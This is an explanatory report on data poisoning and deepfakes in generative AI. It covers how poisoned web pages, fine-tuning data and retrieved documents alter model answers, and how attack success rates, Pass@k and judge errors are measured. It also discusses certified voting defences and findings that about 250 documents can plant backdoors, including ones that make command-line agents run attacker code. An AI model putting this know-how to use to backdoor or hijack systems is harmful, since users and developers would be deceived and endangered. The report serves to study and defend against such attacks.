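# Measuring the impact of data poisoning and deepfakes on generative AI systems

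## What are data poisoning and deepfakes, and how can they affect a generative AI system?

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. Data poisoning means deliberately putting harmful or false material in the data a system trains on, or in the documents it looks up to answer questions. A deepfake is realistic media, made or altered with AI, that misrepresents a person or event.

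Data poisoning attacks an AI system, while a deepfake is usually made with one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, separate the harm people do with generated content from attacks on models, and add another category for AI agents, which take actions as well as producing content. In practice the two problems overlap, because some of what a model produces ends up on the web, where developers get training data for later models.

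### How outside data gets into a model

Developers build a generative model in stages. The first large stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of what a model can recall without looking anything up comes from this stage.

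Pretraining needs more text than any company could write or commission. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion adjustable numbers may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape the public web, and many use Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that the archive holds 194.9 billion page captures, of which 58% (112.7 billion) yielded at least 500 characters of readable text.

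Nobody vets the people who write those pages, so anyone who can publish online can in principle get text into a future model's training data. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address at download time decides what the developer receives. Dataset publishers can close that gap by issuing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file so that the developer can check the download against it. Developers also filter what they collect, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that finding poisoned items in a corpus this large may be very difficult.

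Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on good examples, such as questions paired with ideal answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as answers to maths problems. Post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and easier to inspect, but outsiders still supply part of them. Developers may recruit large numbers of people to write and rate answers, some of whom could be hostile. Many companies also skip the early stages and adapt a model that someone else trained. They inherit the effects of whatever the supplier's data contained, and a dishonest supplier can tamper with the weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model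 poisoning.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) takes place after training. When a user asks something, the system searches the web or a private database and adds what it finds to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Developers use RAG to keep answers accurate and current without retraining the model. It is also the quickest way for outsiders to influence the system's answers. A false page must be collected, pass filtering and go through a long training run before it can alter a model's weights, whereas a search tool may pick up the same page within a day. The influence of a retrieved page is also easier to undo, since it ends once the page drops out of the search results.

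### What counts as data poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. They classify tampering with retrieved documents as indirect prompt injection, which requires control of an outside resource that the model reads while in use, such as a web page, but no access to training. Other researchers use "data poisoning" more loosely, and the NIST taxonomy itself lists "knowledge base poisoning" among the injection techniques, citing PoisonedRAG as an example. The wider sense, which covers both training data and retrieved documents, suits the study of impact better because a person who receives a false answer cannot tell which of the two it came from. Results for the two kinds of attack still need separate treatment, since an attack on retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged.

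The taxonomy classifies attacks on training by what the attacker wants to break. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model, making it unreliable for any use. The oldest known poisoning attacks were of this type. In 2006 researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and in 2008 another team corrupted a spam filter until it began to block legitimate mail. Routine tests reveal such broad damage because the model's accuracy falls overall.

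Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour only on a small number of chosen inputs. A poisoned chatbot might give a false answer about one company or one medicine. This would hardly change the average score over thousands of test questions. Vassilev and colleagues describe these attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a string of characters or a situation. In the first demonstration, in 2017, Gu and colleagues taught an image classifier to put any picture with a small added patch into a class they had chosen. In a chatbot, a trigger phrase could switch off the model's refusals. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of tests containing the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

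Targeted poisoning and backdoors overlap in language models. With an image classifier, the attacker must plant the patch during training and then show it to the finished model. With a chatbot, ordinary users can type the trigger phrase unknowingly. The NIST taxonomy gives a wrong summary set off by a trigger phrase as an example of targeted poisoning. The impact depends on how often the phrase comes up in normal use. A household brand name would come up every day, but a secret string affects nobody until the attacker types it.

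Bad data can also enter training sets without an attacker. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" sounds technical but means nothing, and it has appeared in published scientific papers. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov suspected that it came from a two-column article published in 1959. "Vegetative" was in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and faulty digitisation could have joined them. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology then tested AI models for the phrase. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, models older than OpenAI's GPT-3 do not produce it, and the team thinks it entered through Common Crawl. It also appeared in output from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025),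 in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce.

Testing the finished model usually cannot distinguish an accident like this from an attack. Intent still affects the size of the problem, because an attacker chooses the content and can try again after a failure. AI-written text is another source of accidental contamination. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) describes synthetic material on open platforms such as Wikipedia that looks well made but may contain factual and sourcing errors. Repeated training on such output can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

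### How deepfakes connect to generative AI

Bengio and colleagues limit the term deepfake to AI-generated audio and images that depict people saying or doing things they didn't, or events that never happened. Their definition excludes misleading text written by AI.

Generative models make deepfakes, which is the most direct connection between the two. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2024), the report of a 2023 workshop at Google, reproduces an early example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon. A sceptical observer noticed physically impossible details, and no other picture of the event existed. Such visual errors have become a less dependable clue. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified AI-generated images correctly 62% of the time, and mention software that can clone a voice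 from three seconds of recorded speech.

Once a deepfake is online, a scraper can collect it and a later model can train on it. Barrett and colleagues call this a data feedback loop, and they expect it to amplify the earlier model's errors and biases. Developers have not always known what their image collections contained. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found hundreds of child sexual abuse images in a public dataset behind Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. A deepfake can also reach a model during use, when someone uploads a clip and asks a chatbot whether it is genuine, or when the system retrieves a news item whose writer believed the clip. The answer then depends on how well the chatbot evaluates evidence. A deepfake posted to mislead such systems is itself poisoned data.

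Deepfakes may also change how much people trust media, and perhaps AI. Bengio and colleagues mention worries that deepfakes could undermine court evidence, and that manipulative AI content in general could erode public trust in information systems. People who learn that any video might be fake may start to doubt real ones, though that doubt may not spread to chatbots.

### From exposure to effect to harm

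Studies of these threats measure different things, which can be placed on a chain from exposure to effect to harm. Exposure is how much bad material exists, or how many people and models come across it. Effect is what the material does to them, such as whether a model changes its answers or a viewer believes a clip. Harm is what somebody loses as a result, such as money, health or reputation.

One example of data poisoning is a web page that the reporter Thomas Germain describes in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain put the page on his own little-visited website. It ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and placed him first, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take first place from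 him with a similar article, but the AI answer kept naming Germain.

Each reporter started with a single false article, which had its full effect in one case and none in the other. Germain guesses that his version had more support by then, partly from other blog posts and partly from his BBC article, which repeated the claim while saying it was untrue. Two informal trials cannot settle the cause, especially since the first claim was already circulating when the second began, but they do show that the number of false pages is a poor guide to the number of false answers. Both trials did almost no harm, but Germain also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online, and there the same effect on the model could harm a reader much more.

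Even counting exposure is hard, because a page that nobody reads should count for less than a popular one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* therefore uses an exposure-weighted measure that accounts for how central a page is in the web's network of links.

Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of UK adults report having seen deepfake pornographic images. This figure doesn't show how many viewers believed the images were real. That may matter little to the person depicted, because such an image can harm them even when every viewer knows it is fake. The figure also doesn't show how many people have been victims. In a separate survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Because the surveys covered different populations, dividing one figure by the other would not give a rate of harm.

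A fraudulent call using a fake voice or video may reach only one person, but in documented cases executives have authorised transfers of millions to the fraudsters. A count of deepfakes would include such a call as a single item.

Harm is the area with the least data. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and Bengio and colleagues note that victims and institutions often don't report incidents because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Risk frameworks, which combine the probability of a harm with its severity, therefore have to use assumptions in place of much of the missing data.

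### Reliability and trust

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct and intended output, including under attack. Bengio and colleagues use the word only for performance under the conditions a system was designed for, and treat resistance to attack as part of robustness. Poisoning is a reason to consider the two together, since people can hardly depend on a model that answers well only until a trigger appears. Trust is people's willingness to believe or rely on a source or system, whether or not that trust is deserved. Researchers measure reliability by testing the system, and trust by questioning people or observing their behavior.

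A model's reliability and its users' trust can change independently. A backdoor makes a model less reliable, but users who never encounter the trigger have no reason to trust it less. Users may also miss visible errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Barrett and colleagues describe a New York lawyer who mistook ChatGPT for a search tool and submitted a court filing that included six cases it had made up. Similarly, Germain says that readers of AI search answers seldom click through to the source, so they do not find out how weak it is.

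Trust can also fall while a system stays just as accurate. Someone who has read about deepfakes may dismiss genuine footage, and someone who has heard about chatbots inventing court cases may ignore a chatbot's correct answer. A survey that finds falling trust in chatbots is therefore not by itself evidence of damage. People are also better off if they stop believing chatbots that have been repeating planted falsehoods.

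## How is the success of a poisoning attack measured?

Researchers usually measure a poisoning attack by carrying out the attack themselves. They add harmful examples to a training set, train a model on it, and test the model on inputs with and without the trigger, which is the phrase or pattern meant to set off the harmful behavior.

### Attack success rate and its baselines

As a formula, the attack success rate (ASR) is:

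ASR = triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all triggered tests

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines a poisoning attack's success as its average score over the test prompts. The score for each prompt is usually 0 or 1, but some studies use values in between, such as how toxic a reply is. An average of 60% could then mean that 60% of replies were extremely toxic or that all were moderately toxic.

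A high attack success rate (ASR) does not prove that the trigger caused the behaviour. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, therefore reports the ASR with and without the trigger, and runs the same tests on the original model. In its jailbreaking tests, the attacker wants the trigger to make the model comply with harmful requests. After one attack, the open model Mistral-7B complied with 89.80% of requests containing the trigger, only about 5 percentage points more than the 84.47% the original model complied with when there was no trigger. The same attack on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B gave a similar ASR of 90.91%, but the trigger caused most of that compliance, since the poisoned model complied with only 9.09% of requests without it.

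The measured effect of an attack also depends on the baseline. Without the trigger, the poisoned Mistral complied 57.92% of the time, well below the original model, probably because the attack's training data paired harmful requests that lacked the trigger with safe replies. Adding the trigger raised the poisoned model's compliance by 32 percentage points, which shows how much control the trigger gives the attacker. When both models were given the trigger, the poisoned model's compliance was less than 7 points higher than the original's, which shows how much worse the attack made the model.

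Some behaviours have no useful baseline until late in training. A model that has only been pretrained has not learned to refuse requests, so a backdoor that switches off refusals has no visible effect until post-training is complete. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested other behaviours in its pretraining experiments. One trigger made the model produce gibberish, and another made it switch from English to German.

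### Behaviour without the trigger

For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured clean accuracy:

clean accuracy = untriggered tests without the bad behaviour ÷ all untriggered tests

Clean accuracy in the language-switching test equals 1 minus the attack success rate (ASR) without the trigger. A low score would reveal a backdoor that activates at random, which ordinary users would soon notice. In older work on classifiers, "clean accuracy" means the share of ordinary inputs that the model labels correctly. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a model that answered every question wrongly, but in English, would have perfect clean accuracy in the language-switching test.

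Near-trigger accuracy uses prompts that contain something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself:

near-trigger accuracy = near-trigger tests without the bad behaviour ÷ all near-trigger tests

Low near-trigger accuracy means that the backdoor fires too broadly, so people are more likely to set it off by accident. In one set of runs, Souly and colleagues found that poisoning lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat while clean accuracy stayed the same, so testing clean accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The score depends on which lookalike triggers the tester thinks of, and it is harder to define when the trigger is a whole family of strings. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in agents that run commands on a computer, using file paths containing a company's name as triggers. The backdoor fired about as often on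 new paths as on paths from the poisoned documents. An attacker would want that, so a tester has to decide which paths belong to the family before counting a response to an unfamiliar path as an error.

None of these measures shows whether the model is still good at its job. Researchers check that with standard benchmarks:

capability change = poisoned model's benchmark score − clean model's score

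Souly and colleagues ran eight benchmarks on a poisoned model, and the largest drop was 1.0 percentage point, on a test of logical reasoning. When they ran the clean model on that test, its score differed from the published one by 1.5 points, so the drop could easily be noise. Like other routine tests, benchmarks can reveal broad damage but not a backdoor, because their questions do not contain the trigger.

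### Perplexity

To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which depends on the probability a model gives to each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers measured how much higher the perplexity was for text generated with the trigger than for text generated without it. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

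False but fluent text has low perplexity, so this measure would miss a chatbot that gives false medical advice in good English. In one study, high perplexity was the attacker's goal, but Li and colleagues use perplexity to check whether a defence harms the model's writing. In their targeted-refusal tests, where the trigger makes the model turn down harmless requests, pruning (deleting less important weights) cut the average ASR from 84.09% to 27.20% but raised perplexity from 7.66 to 11.93. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, cut the ASR to 0.09% and left perplexity unchanged.

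### Poison rate and poison count

Studies describe the size of an attack in two ways:

poison rate = poisoned training data ÷ all training data

poison count = number of poisoned documents, examples or tokens

The number of poisoned documents and the poisoning rate can rank attacks differently when datasets differ in size. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Measured by rate alone, the attack on the larger model looks about 22 times smaller, though an attacker would have had to plant the same 250 documents.

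Holding the rate constant causes the opposite problem. At 0.1%, a dataset of 12 billion tokens contains 12 million poisoned tokens, and a dataset of 260 billion contains 260 million. If both attacks succeed, the experiment cannot show whether the larger one needed all the extra poisoned tokens.

The number of poisoned documents is not enough by itself either. Among 500 fine-tuning examples, 250 poisoned ones would be half the data, and someone reading through it would probably notice. Comparisons also depend on whether the dose is measured in documents or tokens. The lowest dose that Hu and colleagues tried on their largest agent in the main series was 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. But those 2,500 documents contained 500,000 tokens in total (0.0005% of 100 billion), or about 200 each. Measured in tokens, the two doses differ by less than a fifth. Readers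 can make such comparisons if a study gives the rate, the number of documents and the number of tokens.

### Repeated attempts and Pass@k

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a backdoor may work on one attempt and not on the next. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of about 1,000 prompts. Their Pass@1 is the share of all replies that contained the malicious command, and their Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one reply did.

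If a prompt has probability p of success on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, at least one of 32 tries succeeds about 81% of the time, so a backdoor that rarely works on a single try can still have a high Pass@32.

With the file-path trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, had a Pass@32 of 92.7%. Suppose every prompt had the same p:

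1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927

(1 − p)^32 = 0.073

1 − p = 0.073^(1/32) ≈ 0.921

p ≈ 7.9%

Real prompts differ in p, so the average p must be at least 7.9%. Raising one prompt's p from 0 to 10% lifts its chance of a success in 32 tries from 0 to about 97%, while raising it from 10% to 100% adds only the last 3 points. An uneven spread of p therefore needs a higher average than an even one to reach the same Pass@32. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because 1 − (1 − p)^32 is a concave function of p, and the average of a concave function cannot exceed the function of the average.

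At the other extreme, the backdoor could fire every time on 92.7% of prompts and never on the rest, in which case Pass@1 would also be 92.7%. The Pass@32 figure alone is therefore consistent with any success rate per try between 7.9% and 92.7%.

Hu and colleagues also report a Pass@1 of 50.9%, far above the 7.9% expected if the backdoor were equally likely to work on every prompt. The backdoor must have worked very often on some prompts and seldom or never on others. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance per try, 32 failures in a row would happen on fewer than one in a billion prompts, but they happened on 7.3%. Pass@1 and Pass@32 are both averages over three training runs, but differences between runs cannot explain the gap, since the lowest Pass@1 was 37.2%. With a rarer trigger, a string that does not occur in ordinary text, Pass@32 was 10.5% and Pass@1 was 1.8%, compared with the 0.35% expected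 if all prompts were equally susceptible.

The researchers prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@1 is more relevant to a person who runs a task once. A study should use the same metric for its baseline, because repeated attempts also make a malicious command more likely when the trigger is absent. On prompts without the rare string, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of replies, but they produced it at least once in 32 attempts on up to 1.0% of prompts.

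### Errors from judges, training runs and small samples

Somebody or something has to decide whether each reply counts as a success. Souly and colleagues had the AI model GPT-4o decide whether replies to harmful requests were refusals. If such a judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes, then

measured ASR = s × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

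A judge with s at 95% and f at 5% would turn a true ASR of 90% into 86%, a small error, but would turn a true ASR of 1% into 5.9%, nearly six times the true value. Judge errors are therefore most serious in studies of weak attacks or strong defences, where the true rate is close to zero. Researchers can estimate s and f by testing the judge on replies that people have already labelled, and then solve the formula for the true rate.

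A simple rule can avoid much of this trouble. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly because its success can be judged objectively and does not depend much on how capable the model is. Hu and colleagues searched each reply for the malicious command, then had an AI judge check a sample of the matches. The judge found that 98.5% of the sampled commands produced with the file-path trigger would have worked if run, as would 93.7% of those produced with the rare string. The judge checked only matching replies, so it could not reveal malicious commands that the search missed.

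Training adds another source of variation through the random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the model's starting weights. Hu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter agent with three seeds and got a Pass@32 between 24.4% and 83.5% for the file-path trigger, with a mean of 51.9%. Testing on about 1,000 prompts gives a sampling error of roughly 3 points either way, far less than the 59-point spread between seeds. More prompts would measure each of the three models more precisely but would do little to predict the result of another run. If the runs are independent, a fourth result has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. A single run at each dose is therefore weak evidence about small differences between doses.

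Finally, a behaviour that never appears in testing may still occur at a low rate. If it has probability p, the chance of seeing it zero times in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the behaviour never appears in 300 tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. With 1,000 tests the limit is about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 occurrences in a million uses.

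After post-training, the poisoned agents in the study by Hu and colleagues produced no malicious commands on a standard set of 300 ordinary prompts. For any one of those agents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of similar prompts that would produce a malicious command. Drawing more replies to the same 300 prompts would not lower this limit much, because replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If one prompt in a million contains an unknown trigger, a tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

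### How consistently studies report these measures

Fendley and colleagues searched for papers on poisoning language models published since 2018 and found 65 that met their criteria. They concluded that few measures are standard across tasks. Even the word "stealthy" has several meanings. Some researchers use it for poison that is hard to detect, and others for an attack that needs little poison.

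The coverage is also uneven. Of the 65 papers, 35 dealt with whether the attack survives defences and 28 with how much poison it needs. Only 23 dealt with whether it survives further fine-tuning, although many companies fine-tune a model before using it. These counts include only papers that contributed to a topic, so others may report a relevant number in passing. Still, an ASR measured straight after poisoning may be a poor guide to the attack's success in the product that reaches users. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the ASR measured again after a change to the model, which makes it easy to compare with the original ASR.

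Their own data collection form records the amount of poison only as a percentage, so it has the same weakness as the studies that omit the count. Comparing percentages is also risky because the percentage an attack needs can depend on whether the labels must look correct. One method they cite reached a 90% ASR by poisoning 0.145% of a dataset when the poisoned examples could carry wrong labels, but it needed 1.5%, about ten times as much, when every label had to look correct to a human checker.

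Many papers count an attack as successful when its ASR exceeds 90%. This threshold makes some sense for a classifier, but an attack that made an agent run a harmful command on 10% of triggered tasks would still be dangerous, even though its ASR is far below 90%.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

A measured ASR is a lower bound on the worst case, because a better method than those tested might do more damage with the same amount of poison. Hu and colleagues, for example, tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents at the same poison rate. One gave a Pass@32 of 3.2%, which alone would have made their agent look almost safe, and the other gave 92.7%.

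A certified defence guarantees that a particular output cannot change if an attacker poisons at most m training items, whatever those items contain. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) achieved this for image classifiers. It split the training data into separate groups, assigning each item based only on its own content, and trained one model on each group. The models then vote on each image's label, and the label with the most votes is chosen. Adding or removing one training item affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

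Suppose that 11 models vote on a picture, eight for "cat" and three for "dog". If an attacker changes two votes from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still wins by six to five, but a third change would make "dog" the winner. The certificate is m = 2, which is half the original gap of five, rounded down. If the gap is even and the runner-up would win a tie, m is one lower. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it is equivalent to removing one item and adding another, possibly in a different group. The result in this example is therefore safe against two additions but only one alteration.

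The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right. If eight of the models mistake a dog for a cat, the guarantee applies to the answer "cat".

How much poison the method can tolerate depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could guarantee it against only nine. More groups mean more votes for the attacker to overturn, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this trade-off may be hard to avoid. If the conjecture is true, voting already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the models need as little data as possible to learn the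 task.

Generated text is much harder to certify than a label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that changing one token changes the context for every later token, so guaranteeing each token separately does not guarantee the sentence. Voting on whole answers is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and models may never produce the same wording even when their answers mean the same thing.

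They therefore distinguish stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. For example, 11 models might vote on the next word of some cleaning advice, with six choosing "water", three "soap" and two "ammonia". An attacker who switches two votes from "water" to "soap" changes the answer, perhaps harmlessly. Making "ammonia" the outright winner takes three switched votes, because two would only tie it with "water". Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the minimum number of votes an attacker must switch to produce any chosen word, and they extend it to phrases and conversations.

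Splitting the data among many models and having them vote certified that an agent's tool calls, the instructions it sends to other software, would stay valid if up to 0.5% of the dataset were changed. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, the method also cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 40–48% to below 6%. Its main drawback is the computation needed to run many models for every answer. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

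A similar approach can protect retrieval. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 defence by Xiang and colleagues in which the system processes each retrieved document separately and then combines the results, which limits the influence of any one false page.

The guarantees from Ghitu and Wicker cover post-training data. If all the voting models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model could sway every vote. Extending the method to pretraining would require training many models from scratch, each on a small part of the pretraining data.

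## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a hidden behaviour in a model?

Researchers used to give the answer as a percentage of the training data. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of that data, an attacker has to write more text to poison a larger dataset, and the biggest models should be the hardest to poison. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 documents were enough for every model size they trained, regardless of the amount of clean text. A year later, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor in AI agents, but it worked reliably only at a far higher dose of poisoned data.

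### The fixed-share assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots using clean post-training data. Three of the four attacks they tested still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the chatbots produce gibberish, and another made them repeat their private instructions. A third attack, which needed no trigger, made them favour a chosen product or a false fact. The fourth, a trigger for complying with harmful requests, did not persist after post-training.

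The researchers then repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned data, cutting the amount tenfold each time. The attack still worked at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, but had no clear effect at 0.0001%. Because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, the experiment could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, ran into the same limit with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of one dataset and counted how often a chosen name, such as Tesla, appeared in replies to triggered prompts. The logarithm of that frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the poison rate. For Microsoft's small model Phi-2 the line was

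log f = 93.94r − 7.22

where f is the share of replies containing "Tesla" and r is the poison rate as a fraction. Each extra percentage point of poison therefore multiplied the frequency by about 2.6.

The line fitted some cases much better than others. For Llama-3-8B and the name "Trump", it predicts that a poison rate of 3% would put the name in nearly 190% of replies, which is impossible. The dataset also stayed the same size, so the share and number of poisoned examples rose together.

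Some early work reported the number of poisoned examples rather than a percentage. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reported that 100 mislabelled examples made a model with 3 billion parameters misread 92.8% of negative texts mentioning James Bond as positive. Their training set had only about 5,000 examples, so those 100 were also about 2% of it. To find out whether the number or the percentage mattered, researchers had to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed.

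### The same 250 documents in small and large models

Souly and colleagues did this by training 72 models from scratch. They trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a model whose developers found that the ratio made good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each combination at random points in training, and ran each version with three random seeds (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

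To test the gibberish trigger, the researchers gave each model 300 text openings with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models trained at the standard ratio. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (420,000 of 260 billion).

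The backdoor also emerged at a similar stage of training in every model. Halfway through, a small model and a large one had both been trained on about half of the poisoned documents, and the trigger affected them to a similar degree. The effect was most similar across models in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text. The main comparison cannot separate the effects of model size and dataset size because the two grew together. The extra runs with the smaller models come closer to separating them, because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same. The attack still worked about equally well in those runs.

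#### Other behaviours and later stages of training

The number 250 applies to one behaviour, so the team also varied the amount of poisoned data for its English-to-German backdoor. They started with a published copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through training. They then continued training it with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. At every percentage, the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far.

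The number of poisoned samples needed also depended somewhat on how they were spread across batches. A model updates its weights once per batch, which here contained 1,024 samples. When many poisoned samples fell in the same batch, planting the backdoor took more of them in total. The researchers suspect that the backdoor requires a certain number of separate updates. In another test, they trained the model on fully poisoned batches, starting about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, or almost at the end. Four batches produced a high ASR each time, although that is roughly 4,000 samples, far more than 250. The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference.

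Fine-tuning required fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested, although 90 examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and only 0.09% of the largest.

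The team also fitted a formula to these GPT-3.5 results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the number of training examples and b the number of poisoned ones. To keep the attack success rate constant as n grows, b has to rise only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples requires only about five more poisoned ones. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is better treated as a description of how slowly b grows than as a law.

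The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In one series of experiments with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate (ASR) from 20 to 90. A developer's ordinary choices can therefore change the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs severalfold.

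Further training on clean data also weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on at least 1,700 more clean batches after the language-switching attack had reached an ASR near 100%. The ASR fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the fine-tuning experiments, clean examples that came after all the poison eventually brought the ASR close to zero. Clean data weakens a backdoor less when the poison is scattered across a web corpus, because some of the poison will appear late in training.

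### Backdoors in agents that run commands

Gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. Hu and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes an agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's code. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned.

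The team then post-trained the models on clean data only, turning them into command-line agents, which carry out requests by writing terminal commands. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on more than 140,000 examples, continued with training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

The file-path trigger could come up in the named company's everyday work, whereas the attacker would have to put the rare string somewhere the agent would read it. The results below are Pass@32 scores at the end of post-training for the more effective of the two styles of poisoned document tested. The range across three training runs is in brackets.

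| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

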